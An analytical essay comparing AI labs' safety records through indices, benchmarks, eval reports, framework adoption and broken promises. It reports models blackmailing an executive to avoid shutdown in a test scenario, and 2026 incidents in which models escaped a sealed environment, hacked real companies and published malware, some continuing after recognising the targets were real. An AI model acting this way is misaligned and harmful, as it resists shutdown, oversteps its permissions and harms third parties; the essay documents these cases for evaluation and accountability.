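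This reply is weaker now than when Karnofsky gave it. He said he would be very surprised if Elon Musk secretly wanted to slow down, but fourteen months later Musk and Altman both responded favourably to Amodei's call for slower development. It is easy to speak well of a slowdown, and Karnofsky may still be right about other companies and about China. But if several leading labs do want to slow down, the comparison with littering seems to fit them better than the one with tigers.

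Carlsmith treats the moral question separately from the calculation. He writes that no private company should be able to impose such a risk on everyone, and that the only viable justification for trying to build superintelligence is that somebody else might build it anyway. He doesn't conclude that Anthropic should shut down alone, since some competitors say they will continue whatever anyone else does.

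If a lab really did cut everyone's risk from 20% to 18.7%, the people in danger would have good reason to want it to exist, though nobody had asked them. The objection is harder to answer when the numbers are the lab's own estimates. Raising *s* from 15% to 20%, or *a* from three months to eight, would turn the example's benefit into harm, and founders with billions of dollars at stake could easily make errors of that size in their own favour. A firm rule against imposing such risks would sometimes forbid a lab that would have helped, but it would also stop founders from convincing themselves to start a harmful one.

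Anyone who thinks the consequences matter will probably still have to guess at *r* and *m*, because they depend on how hard it is to control systems that don't exist yet. The labs' conduct so far offers better evidence on the other quantities. The evidence on *s* and *d* includes whether the labs' models and practices are safer than their rivals' and whether those rivals copied them. The labs' record on promises that were expensive to keep is a guide to how they would behave if they had a decisive system. If they have helped bring about restraint across the industry, *g* could be large enough to make up for many lost months.

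## Whether these labs' models and practices are safer, and whether rivals copied them

### Ratings of company practice

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is probably the fullest recent comparison of how AI companies handle safety. The institute is a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, and in 2023 it organised an open letter asking for a pause in AI development. For the July edition, seven outside experts, including Stuart Russell, graded nine companies using 37 indicators in six areas, such as how a company tests for dangerous abilities, how well it protects whistleblowers and what harm its products have done. The experts gave one letter grade for each area and decided for themselves how much each indicator mattered. The institute then averaged the grades, counting an A as 4.0 and an F as 0.

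The table gives the overall scores and the grades in four of the six areas.

| Company | Overall score | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | B− | B− | D+ | B+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ | D+ | B− |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C | D | B− |
| Meta | 1.32 | D− | C− | F | D+ |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | C− | D− | F | D |
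| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | C− | D− | F | D |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D | F | D |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | D− | F | F | D− |
| Mistral (France) | 0.33 | F | F | F | D− |

The three safety-branded labs scored higher than all the other companies. Google DeepMind finished 0.69 points ahead of Meta and 0.65 points behind Anthropic. But no company got more than a D+ for existential safety, which covers plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human ability. None of the nine companies had run controlled trials of whether its flagship model helps people cause harm, and almost none had let independent experts review its safety tests.

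Companies can also raise their grades by publishing more. The institute relied mostly on public documents, plus a questionnaire that five of the nine companies returned. It could not verify the companies' statements, and it acknowledges that it is hard to tell a company that does little from one that discloses little. The 37 indicators included returning the questionnaire and endorsing an October 2025 statement against developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and controllable.

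This makes the gap between the companies look larger than the evidence about their products suggests. Averaging the letter grades puts the three safety-branded labs about two points ahead of the other six on information sharing, but only 1.4 points ahead on current harms, the area closest to what the models do. On current harms, Google DeepMind is only a third of a grade ahead of Z.ai and Alibaba. One reviewer complained that companies promote their products as safer than the alternatives when, for the largest risks, the differences are marginal.

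Openness still has some value for safety, because outsiders can't criticise tests they don't know about. The index is good evidence that the safety-branded labs do more testing and explain more of it, but weaker evidence that their models are less dangerous.

### The same tests on every company's models

The institute also compiled results, as of May 2026, from four sets of tests that gave models from different companies the same tasks. HELM Safety, from Stanford, combines five tests, mostly of whether a model handles harmful requests properly. AIR-Bench measures how many of 5,694 improper requests a model refuses, across 314 kinds of risk. TrustLLM covers truthfulness, privacy, fairness and several other qualities. The Center for AI Safety's dashboard combines six tests, including tests of whether attackers can get an AI agent to disobey its instructions and whether a model lies under pressure.

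| Model | HELM Safety | AIR-Bench | TrustLLM | Center for AI Safety (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 (Anthropic) | 0.96 | 0.86 | 0.62 | 34.8 |
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.58 | 42.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google DeepMind) | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.57 | 57.7 |
| Grok 4.3 (xAI) | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.57 | 47.1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.57 | 60.2 |
| GLM 5.1 (Z.ai) | 0.81 | 0.94 | 0.58 | 54.5 |
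| Qwen 3.6 Max (Alibaba) | 0.98 | 0.86 | 0.60 | 56.3 |
| Mistral Large | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 69.3 |

There were no results for Meta's model, and most of these companies have since released newer ones.

These results favour the safety-branded labs much less clearly than the grades do. Alibaba's model came first on HELM Safety and Z.ai's on AIR-Bench. Gemini and Grok had identical scores on three of the four sets, and Grok did better on the fourth, although reviewers gave xAI an F overall and Google DeepMind a C. The three safety-branded labs averaged 0.85 on AIR-Bench. The others averaged 0.84 without Mistral, which did worst on everything.

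The Center for AI Safety's tests separate the companies more. On a test of resistance to attacks against AI agents, where lower is better, GPT-5.5 scored 41.5 and Claude 44.5, while Gemini scored 68 and Grok, DeepSeek and Mistral all scored about 90. Companies have a commercial reason to do well here, because customers don't want to buy an agent that a stranger can take over. But another test uses expert virology questions that a model should refuse because the answers could help someone do great harm. Claude failed to refuse 42% of them, Grok 44%, GPT-5.5 84%, and Gemini 99.5%, which is about the same as the Chinese models.

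So Anthropic's model has a fairly consistent lead, OpenAI's is strong on most tests but not on virology, and Google DeepMind's looks much like the models of companies that make no special claim to safety. Anthropic's reputation for safety would therefore often have led a buyer to a safer model, while Google DeepMind's would have been little help in judging Gemini.

A test score also applies only to the model as its developer set it up. GLM 5.1 refused 94% of the requests in AIR-Bench, but Z.ai published its weights with no protection against tampering, so users can train the refusals away. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind keep the weights of their best models private, as do xAI and Meta. Whether a model's weights are public may matter more for misuse than anything in the table.

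Cross-company tests from 2025 gave similarly mixed results. In June, Anthropic published an experiment in which 16 models from several companies each managed a fictional firm's email. In the best-known version, the emails showed that an executive planned to shut the model down and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed the executive in 96% of runs, compared with 80% for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta, and 79% for DeepSeek-R1. The researchers designed the scenario to leave the models few other options, so these figures don't predict ordinary behaviour, but they do suggest that Anthropic's models had no special protection against this kind of failure. OpenAI and Anthropic also tested each other's models that summer. Anthropic found OpenAI's o3 at least as well behaved as its own models overall, but GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 more willing to help with misuse.

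Small technical choices can change a ranking. HELM Safety includes a multiple-choice test of social bias on which Gemini scored exactly zero. Random guessing would have gotten about a third of the answers right, so the zero probably reflects a fault in the testing. Gemini's average of 0.87 leaves this result out. Including it would lower the average to 0.70 and move Gemini from joint fourth place to seventh.

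### When better scores only mean a more capable model

A model can also do better on a safety test just because it is more capable. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, measured how often this happens. They worried that a company could train a larger model, score higher on "safety" tests, and announce progress in safety when it had only improved capabilities.

The researchers began with the scores of 26 chat models on a dozen tests of general ability, such as mathematics, medical questions and common sense. Models that do well on one test tend to do well on the others, so the researchers could combine the results into a single capability score for each model. That score captured about 71% of the variation among the models. They then ranked the models by capability and by their results on a given safety test, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings. A correlation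 of 100% would mean that the safety test put the models in exactly the same order as the capability score, while a correlation near zero would mean that the test measured something other than capability.

Scores on MT-Bench, a conversation test that developers used to measure alignment with human preferences, had a 78.7% correlation with capability. The correlation was 62.1% for Chatbot Arena, where the public votes for the better of two answers. The capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another, so these two "alignment" tests measured capability about as well as a typical capability test. MT-Bench scores also had a 79.8% correlation with the amount of computing used in training.

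More capable models can still be safer despite this result. A model that understands instructions better will make fewer accidental mistakes, which helps users whether the improvement is called safety or capability. But any lab that builds larger models will get this benefit, so a safety-branded lab can't credit it to special care. Ren and colleagues also warn that a low correlation with capability doesn't make a safety test good, since the test may measure neither capability nor safety.

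The models in the study are now very old, and some of the smallest could barely hold a conversation, so the study's figures are less useful today than its idea. The Future of Life Institute cites the study to explain why it uses the Center for AI Safety's tests, on which capable models don't automatically do well. That makes these tests the best of the four sets for judging whether a lab has made a special effort on safety. Anthropic and OpenAI took the top two places, which suggests that their lead isn't only due to more capable models. Google DeepMind came sixth of eight, despite having one of the most capable models on the list.

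### What the companies' own reports prove

To judge models' most dangerous abilities, outsiders mostly rely on tests that the companies run and describe themselves. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all publish reports on whether a new model could help someone make a biological weapon or carry out a serious cyberattack. In June 2025, Zach Stein-Perlman concluded in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* that these reports usually failed to explain why the results meant that a model was safe. The models often appeared to score well, and a high score on these tests is evidence of a dangerous ability.

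A companion post, *New website analyzing AI companies' model evals*, gives examples. OpenAI said its models were on the cusp of being able to help novices create known biological threats, which implied they couldn't yet. But its o3 model matched or substantially outperformed human experts on three of the four biology tests in the report, and did so well on the other that OpenAI thought the test was becoming too easy. OpenAI didn't say what result would have changed its mind. Anthropic claimed to have shown that Claude 3.7 Sonnet couldn't do software tasks that take a person two to eight hours. Stein-Perlman thought Anthropic hadn't tried hard enough to get the model's best performance on at least one of the tests.

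That second fault is especially serious, because a developer can make almost any model look harmless by testing it badly. If testers give a model poor tools or only one attempt, they will underestimate the danger from a criminal who later gives it good tools and a hundred attempts. Stein-Perlman added that the companies didn't share enough information for outsiders to tell how large the underestimate was.

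Still, he could criticise these three labs in detail only because they had published their results. As *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations* (2025) points out, publishing results lets other people scrutinise the methods. But the problem Stein-Perlman described had not gone away a year later, when the Future of Life Institute's reviewers found that companies still rarely set numerical thresholds for what counts as dangerous. Only OpenAI explained how its outside testing related to its own use of a model, and it disclosed that the outside tests had finished only after staff had been using the model widely for some time.

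### Models that broke into real systems

In July 2026, several OpenAI models escaped from an isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the models ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of at least one, and downloaded four private collections of code. They also got into OpenAI's own systems and could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for one of its security monitoring tools.

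OpenAI disclosed the breach on 21 July, and two days later Anthropic began looking for similar cases. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports on a search of 141,006 test runs. In all three incidents, Claude was doing an exercise that required it to break into a fictional company's computers and find a hidden piece of information. Claude was told in its instructions that it had no internet access, but it did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the contractor that had built the exercise.

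Claude Opus 4.7 found a real company with the same name as the fictional one and attacked it in four runs. Each time, it recognised that the company's systems were real and continued. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to PyPI, the public library from which most Python programs get their components, and 15 real computers installed it within about an hour. An unreleased research model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped when it realised the company was real.

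Meta announced a case of its own on 5 August (CBS News, *Meta says its AI model breached a third-party company during testing*). Meta said the model had exploited a security flaw in another firm's service, much as in the earlier cases, in a statement quoted in Deccan Chronicle's *Meta AI Model Hacks Another Company During Testing* (2026).

Google disclosed its incidents even later. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reports that Gemini broke into three companies in May, once by guessing passwords and twice by using credentials left in a public code repository. Irregular had run these tests too, and says it told the relevant labs in late July. Google confirmed the incidents on 18 September, about seven weeks later, after The Wall Street Journal had found out about them.

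Incident counts are a poor basis for ranking the companies, because they depend partly on how much each company tests and searches. Anthropic has disclosed the most incidents, but it searched 141,006 runs, and only six of them involved one of the three incidents it found. If it had checked a random 10,000, it would have had about a one-in-three chance of finding any. Even the full search missed a fourth incident, from January, which staff found in August while preparing files for an outside investigation. No similar cases at xAI or DeepSeek appear in the coverage. Those companies may have had none, may not have looked, or may run few tests of this kind. A company that never tests its model's hacking skills avoids accidents during such tests, but it releases the model without knowing how well it can hack.

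The incidents also aren't independent, because the same contractor's mistake affected several labs. Incidents at four companies in three months are therefore weaker evidence than they seem about how careful each company was. They do show that none of the four, including those that promote themselves as safety-focused, had properly checked whether the contractor had sealed off the tests.

How each model behaved is slightly better evidence. According to Sabin, Gemini stopped as soon as it realised that the companies were real, whereas Claude Opus 4.7 did not. OpenAI's models did something more alarming than either, because they broke out of a sealed environment, while the other two used access that had been left open. But the models were doing different exercises, and outsiders mostly have to rely on the companies' own accounts of what happened.

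In July, Anthropic wrote that its incidents were closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, and contrasted them with OpenAI's. It was also cautiously optimistic because its newest model had stopped by itself. In September, after re-running parts of the incidents with altered evidence, Anthropic withdrew much of this account. It now thought its models had been reckless and had reasoned in a biased way, choosing to believe they were in a simulation when the evidence suggested otherwise. The newest model's decision to stop may have been luck, since it usually carried on attacking when researchers replayed the episode.

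The July summary made Claude look better than it was, both on its own and compared with OpenAI's models, as critics of the labs' conflicts of interest would expect. But Anthropic published the correction itself within weeks and agreed to let METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, investigate independently with access to records and staff. OpenAI's technical report appeared alongside reports from two outside research firms, though Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face*, noted that the company still hadn't disclosed everything.

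Anthropic then built a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident to test its newer models. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of attempts, and Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in about 30%. This looks like progress, but the newer models did harm only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated, so nobody can be sure how they would behave if they mistook a real environment for a simulation. Anthropic's standard pre-release checks had given no warning of misbehaviour this serious. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also mentions a case separate from the misconfigured test, in which the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access and the model took a series of unauthorised actions there.

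The most worrying thing about the labs' practices is how long the break-ins went unnoticed. The lab with the best safety rating took about seven months to discover the January incident, and began looking only after a rival had announced a breach. The two victims that Anthropic managed to reach in July hadn't noticed anything. But Anthropic quickly followed OpenAI's example, which is slight evidence that labs copy one another's good behaviour.

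### How safety frameworks spread

Safety frameworks are the best-documented case of possible copying. In September 2023, Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sorted models into levels of danger, loosely modelled on the levels laboratories use for handling germs. Anthropic promised to pause if a model became more dangerous than the company's safeguards could handle. OpenAI published a test version of its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. Meta published its framework in February 2025, and xAI published a draft the same month. These four later frameworks have the same basic structure as Anthropic's.

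The order fits Amodei's story of a race to the top, but OpenAI might have written something like its framework in 2024 even if Anthropic had never existed. Anthropic wasn't the only source of the idea. METR, then called ARC Evals and part of Christiano's Alignment Research Center, had been promoting such policies and helped Anthropic with its own. Christiano and Anthropic's founders had all worked at OpenAI, and people at these labs had been discussing similar ideas for years.

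Governments also asked companies to publish safety policies. The British government did so before its AI summit in November 2023, and recommended an approach very like Anthropic's. At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks before a third summit in Paris the following February. Google DeepMind published its framework a few days before the Seoul summit, and Meta and xAI published theirs within days of the Paris one. Meta published 17 months after Anthropic, in the week before the deadline, so it was probably responding to the deadline rather than to competitive pressure from Anthropic.

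The summits can't fully explain which companies published frameworks, because Mistral and Z.ai also signed in Seoul, and according to the Future of Life Institute neither had published one by June 2026. Alibaba and DeepSeek had none either. Among the nine companies in the index, the five with frameworks are all American or, in Google DeepMind's case, American-owned, and they compete for the same staff and customers. That fits Amodei's account of how recruitment spreads good practice, but the closer attention these companies received from American journalists and legislators could also explain it.

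Laws are now a major reason AI developers publish safety frameworks. California has required the largest developers to publish one since January 2026, New York and Illinois have passed related legislation, and the European Union's code of practice asks for a similar one. The Future of Life Institute links the latest round of longer, more detailed frameworks to approaching legal deadlines in the United States and Europe. Any large company selling advanced AI in those places would probably have a framework by now, whatever Anthropic had done in 2023.

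Anthropic's most plausible contribution was to speed all this up. Its policy gave OpenAI something to respond to and gave officials a working example, and lawmakers find it easier to require a document that several companies already publish. I would guess the policy brought OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's frameworks forward by a few months to a year. It probably had less effect on Meta's and xAI's, and it had no visible effect on the four companies that still have no framework.

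A framework also lowers the risk only if it changes what a company does. The institute's reviewers found that OpenAI's leaders can overrule the group that advises them on safety. It was unclear who at Google DeepMind could stop a release that executives wanted. Meta kept some of its thresholds secret, and xAI had no procedure for how a worrying test result should affect a release decision. Rivals copied the document much more closely than the commitment behind it, as expected if companies copy what is visible and easy to adopt.

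### Research methods that spread

Safety research has spread between labs more easily. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind together introduced the modern form of RLHF in 2017. OpenAI used it in 2022 to make its language models follow instructions, Anthropic described its own version a few months later, and Meta used it for Llama 2 in 2023. The method spread partly because people changed jobs. Several of Anthropic's founders had worked on RLHF at OpenAI.

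Anthropic published constitutional AI in December 2022. In September 2023, Google researchers tested its central idea, which is to replace human ratings with a model's judgements, and found that it worked about as well for tasks such as summarising text. They credited Anthropic's earlier work, so Anthropic clearly influenced them. The safety method also saved money, since asking a model to compare two answers costs far less than asking a person.

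The best example of copying without an obvious commercial motive comes from interpretability. A sparse autoencoder is a tool that breaks down the activity inside a language model into many patterns, some of which people can recognise, such as one that appears when the text is about the Golden Gate Bridge. Anthropic published results from using sparse autoencoders on a very small model in October 2023 and on one of its commercial models in May 2024. OpenAI applied the method to GPT-4 that June, and Google DeepMind released a large free collection of sparse autoencoders in July.

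Anthropic probably sped this up, but it wasn't the only source. An independent group had published the same basic method a few weeks before Anthropic's first paper. Jan Leike co-wrote OpenAI's paper but had left for Anthropic by the time it came out. In a field this small, it is often impossible to tell whether one lab influenced another or the same few people were talking to each other.

It is also unclear how much the copying improved safety. In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that sparse autoencoders had done worse than simpler methods at the practical task of spotting harmful requests, and said it would put less work into them. Rivals do useful research when they test a method and find its limits, but this result means that counting the labs that have adopted Anthropic's ideas will overstate how much those ideas have lowered the risk.

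### What spread the other way

Labs have also copied looser rules. When OpenAI revised its framework in April 2025, it said it might relax its requirements if another developer released a dangerous system without comparable safeguards. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers found that Google DeepMind had since in effect dropped earlier commitments to pause, that Meta had weakened its own, and that Anthropic's 2026 revision had made a pause depend partly on what its competitors do. One reviewer thought Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board", but OpenAI had loosened its framework first, so Anthropic was at least as much a follower as a leader.

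Between 2024 and 2026, the four companies also all dropped their bans on military uses of their models and sought defence contracts. Some people think democracies need military AI, and Anthropic has kept limits on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. But these reversals show how quickly a restriction can disappear across the industry once it becomes expensive to be the only company that keeps it.

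The competitor clauses in these frameworks let a lab lower its safety standards when a rival is careless. This is defensible, because if a careful lab stops and a careless one carries on, the careful lab loses its influence and the dangerous model appears anyway. Conditional promises can also help rivals cooperate if each lab promises to hold back when the others do, but most of these clauses don't require a lab to hold back or raise its standards when its rivals are careful.

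They also make the least careful serious competitor more important. If xAI released a model that could help with biological weapons and lacked proper safeguards, OpenAI could decide that its own safeguards were no longer worth keeping. Google DeepMind and Anthropic could then cite two careless rivals instead of one. OpenAI might well keep its safeguards, but its framework would allow it to drop them. If it did drop them, *d* in the earlier formula, the share by which a lab's example cuts its rivals' risk, would become negative for OpenAI.

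## Whether the labs kept their promises when keeping them was costly

A lab whose framework makes an exception for careless rivals can lower its standards without breaking its word. Promises with no such exception are a better guide to how a lab would behave if it had a system that could cause a catastrophe. Such a lab would be under more pressure to continue than any lab has been so far. A lab that drops a promise to save a few billion dollars would probably also drop it under that greater pressure.

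### OpenAI's board and its power to stop a release

On 20 November 2015, Altman told Musk that OpenAI's bylaws would require the board's consent to release any technology that "potentially compromises the safety of humanity". Researchers' employment contracts would refer to the rule, according to the emails OpenAI published. Musk replied with objections to the legal structure and the plan for paying staff, but did not mention the safety rule.

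OpenAI didn't mention the rule when it announced its plans in December, so outsiders could never hold it to that promise. Altman also didn't specify in his email who would decide that a technology was dangerous enough to go to the board. Helen Toner, who was on the board when ChatGPT launched, later said that the directors learned about the launch from Twitter. The launch wouldn't have broken the 2015 rule, because ChatGPT posed little threat to humanity, but directors can't refuse consent for a product they hear about after its release.

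OpenAI made a broader promise in its 2018 charter: "Our primary fiduciary duty is to humanity." When it set up the capped-profit company a year later, it left the nonprofit's board in charge and capped the first investors' returns at 100 times their investment. The nonprofit would own anything above the investors' caps. OpenAI advised investors to think of their money "in the spirit of a donation".

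OpenAI said it made the change because it needed more computing power than donations could pay for. The founders had expected this for some time. In July 2017 Brockman told Musk that OpenAI should remain a nonprofit only until the end of that year, then become a for-profit company that also made hardware, and at some unknown date a government project. Sutskever thought at the time the hardware for AGI would cost less than $10 billion.

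The board tested its control of OpenAI on 17 November 2023, when four directors dismissed Altman. They said he had not been "consistently candid" with them, but gave no examples. Investors had been about to buy employees' shares at a price that valued OpenAI at around $86 billion, and his dismissal put the sale in doubt. Microsoft offered jobs to Altman and anyone who followed him. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave, including Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal. Altman returned within five days, and Toner and McCauley left the board.

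During the crisis, OpenAI's board offered Amodei the job of chief executive or a merger with Anthropic, and he declined both, according to *Two Anthropics* (Dubach, 2026). Dubach thinks Amodei could not have given up more to show that he cared about safety. The refusals seem weaker evidence than that, because Amodei already ran his own company and would have taken over a staff in revolt. The merger offer was also the closest OpenAI has come to joining forces with a safety-minded rival, as its charter had envisaged, though nobody seems to have invoked the charter.

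The law firm that later reviewed the dismissal for OpenAI found that it resulted from a breakdown in trust between Altman and the board, not from worries about the safety of OpenAI's products or the pace of its research, and that Altman's conduct hadn't required his removal. So the board wasn't trying to stop a dangerous model. But a board that couldn't replace one executive against the wishes of staff and investors would probably have struggled to block a very profitable release, since employees with shares would again have had a strong reason to revolt.

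### A fifth of OpenAI's computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI promised to spend "20% of the compute we've secured to date" on aligning superintelligence over the next four years. A new Superalignment team, led by Sutskever and Jan Leike, would do the work. Keeping the promise would leave fewer chips for training new products and serving customers, at a time when every AI company was short of chips.

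The promise was smaller than it sounded, because "to date" fixed it at a fifth of the computing power OpenAI had in 2023. If OpenAI's computing power then grew tenfold, that amount would be only 2% of the total.

OpenAI seems to have missed even this target. Former staff told Fortune in 2024 that the team never received anything close to the promised share and that managers repeatedly turned down its requests. Leike resigned that May and wrote that his team had been "sailing against the wind" and had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Sutskever left the same week, and OpenAI dissolved the team less than a year after announcing it.

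OpenAI said it would spread the work across its other research groups, and Altman agreed with Leike that the company had more to do. Alignment research elsewhere in OpenAI may have made up some of the shortfall. Outsiders can't check, because OpenAI hasn't published how much computing power the team received. It also never set a yearly schedule or defined what would count as alignment work. A lab could make a promise like this easier to believe by publishing the figures every quarter and letting an auditor confirm them.

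### The 2025 conversion and Musk's lawsuit

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to turn its business into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose against shareholders' financial interests. The nonprofit that controlled the business would have received shares but lost control. Former employees and other charities objected. More importantly, OpenAI needed to satisfy the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities there. After talks with both, OpenAI announced in May 2025 that the nonprofit would keep control.

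OpenAI completed the conversion that October. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation and kept its power over the company's board, but the limit on investors' profits ended. OpenAI argued that it needed far more capital than anyone had imagined in 2019, and that investors wanted ordinary shares. Keeping the old structure could have cost OpenAI a large part of SoftBank's planned investment, which SoftBank had the right to cut if OpenAI didn't restructure by the end of 2025.

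AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports that investors valued OpenAI at $852 billion by May 2026. At that valuation, the Foundation's 26% stake would be worth about $220 billion, which may well be more than the nonprofit would have received under the old rules if OpenAI had become an ordinary success. But the founders designed the cap in case AGI produced almost unlimited wealth. The nonprofit would then have received nearly all of that wealth, whereas now it would get roughly a quarter.

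Musk had sued in 2024, accusing Altman and Brockman of breaking a commitment to keep OpenAI a nonprofit and of enriching themselves. He had given OpenAI $38 million in its early years, and Brockman revealed at the trial that his own stake was worth about $30 billion. Musk asked for $150 billion in damages, to go to a charitable trust, and for the court to undo the for-profit structure (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*). OpenAI answered that nobody had promised it would remain a nonprofit forever, and that Musk had known this. Its published records offer some support, showing that in September 2017 Musk registered a public benefit corporation as a possible new form for OpenAI and wanted a majority of the shares.

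On 18 May 2026, after three weeks of testimony and two hours of deliberation, the jury found that Musk had missed the three-year deadline for suing. The jury was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted its finding and dismissed the claims. The court therefore never decided whether the founders' early messages had created a binding charitable promise, or whether the restructuring had broken one. Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal.

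The verdict didn't clear OpenAI of breaking its word. It suggests that the courts are a poor way to enforce a lab's founding promises, because a donor who waits to see how a restructuring affects the charity may miss the deadline to sue. The two attorneys general got more from OpenAI by negotiating privately than Musk did by going to trial.

### The conditions of DeepMind's sale to Google

When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, the founders reportedly insisted that nobody use DeepMind's technology for military purposes and that an ethics board oversee it. Later press accounts described an agreement giving that board control of any human-level AI DeepMind built. Neither company has published the terms, so their exact wording isn't known.

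Google never said who sat on the ethics board. DeepMind's leaders spent years negotiating for a legal structure that would make them more independent, but The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that Google had ended the talks. To agree, Google would have had to give up some control over a laboratory on which it had spent billions of dollars.

The military condition weakened more gradually. In 2018, after its staff protested against a Pentagon contract, Google published principles that ruled out AI for weapons. In 2024, about 200 people at Google DeepMind signed a letter asking the company to drop its military contracts. Google removed the weapons ban from its principles in February 2025. Hassabis helped write the public explanation, which was that democracies should lead AI development and that companies and governments sharing democratic values should work together.

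Hassabis may sincerely have changed his mind about military AI since 2014, as many people have. But because the terms were secret, outsiders can't tell whether Google broke the condition, renegotiated it with the founders, or had agreed to something narrower in the first place. A secret promise also puts no one's reputation at risk, so DeepMind's founders could rely only on their own bargaining power, much of which they gave up when they sold the company.

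### Whether Anthropic promised to stay behind the frontier

Several people who spoke with Amodei in Anthropic's early years came away believing that the company wouldn't push the frontier forward. One of them, the early investor Dustin Moskovitz, thought this was an explicit policy. The writer Gwern Branwen recalled a long conversation with Amodei in October 2022. As Branwen understood it, Anthropic would build models at or beyond the frontier for its own research, but would release only "second-best" ones to avoid provoking its rivals.

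Anthropic's and Amodei's public statements were much vaguer. On a podcast, Amodei said that "we shouldn't be racing ahead" or building models much bigger than other organisations' models. He wanted to do safety work on models "reasonably close to state of the art". In its 2023 *Core views*, Anthropic said it aimed to be thoughtful about demonstrating frontier capabilities. A careful reader would have expected Anthropic to show some restraint, but not to rule out having the best model.

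The dispute became public in March 2024, when Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus and advertised it as better than its competitors. Some employees said that staying behind had never been a commitment but was more like the company's strategy at the time. One said they had understood, even before joining, that the plan was to think carefully about when to release models. Others pointed out that Claude 3 was only slightly better than GPT-4, which was already a year old. That defence no longer works now that Anthropic's best public model ranks first.

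Anthropic seems to have told investors something different from what Amodei told Branwen. In its 2023 investor presentation, it predicted that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up". Branwen thought the two accounts could still be consistent, because a company can lead in private and release something weaker. But such a promise would restrain only Anthropic's launches, and the company would still have been racing to develop better models.

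Most likely, Amodei described a real intention, his listeners took it for a promise, and the company changed course after ChatGPT came out. Keeping to the original plan would have cost Anthropic a large part of its revenue, since many customers pay for the most capable model. Even if Anthropic made no promise, it benefited from the impression that it had, because people who worried about a race were more willing to work for the company, fund it or defend it when they thought it wasn't trying to win one. Anthropic could easily have corrected them when its plans changed, but it doesn't seem to have done so.

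### The promise to hold back a model without adequate safeguards

Anthropic put its most important promise in writing. The change log of its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) summarises it as a commitment "not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards". The 2023 policy set protections for each level of danger, and Anthropic had to have them ready before it trained or deployed a model at that level.

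The promise had its first serious test in May 2025, when Anthropic couldn't rule out that Claude Opus 4 would help a novice make a biological weapon. It released the model with the stricter protections, including separate programs that check users' requests and the model's answers for dangerous biological content. Anthropic (2026) wrote that it had done this "at reasonable costs". But eight days before the release, it had relaxed the security standard that went with those protections, so that it no longer had to guard against sophisticated insiders stealing the model. Anthropic argued that the few employees capable of such a theft hardly affected this risk. That may be right, but the timing makes it look as though the company adjusted the standard to what it could manage.

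Anthropic dropped the general promise on 24 February 2026. Its main reason was that if careful companies paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful ones could no longer do useful safety research. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that "it wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models", as Futurism reported.

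The company also gave practical reasons. It had found that tests often couldn't settle whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing them didn't prove that the risk was high. More thorough laboratory trials took so long that stronger models were available before the trials finished. One company might also be unable to provide some of the later protections alone. Anthropic cited the research organisation RAND, which judged that security good enough to stop the most capable governments was "currently not possible". Anthropic had also hoped that governments would act as the dangers became clearer, but the US government mostly hadn't.

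Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. If it has a significant lead with a highly capable model, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk. If all its serious competitors can make such an argument about their own models, it will wait until its protections are at least as good as theirs. It makes no promise to delay if a careless competitor is close behind, the situation that people who worry about racing fear most.

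Holden Karnofsky, who worked on the policy, defended the change in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He pointed out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. But Anthropic already knew in 2023 that its rivals might not stop, and it gained a great deal of goodwill by appearing willing to stop anyway. The company was worth around $4 billion when it made the promise, according to Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*. Investors valued it at $380 billion by the month it dropped the promise.

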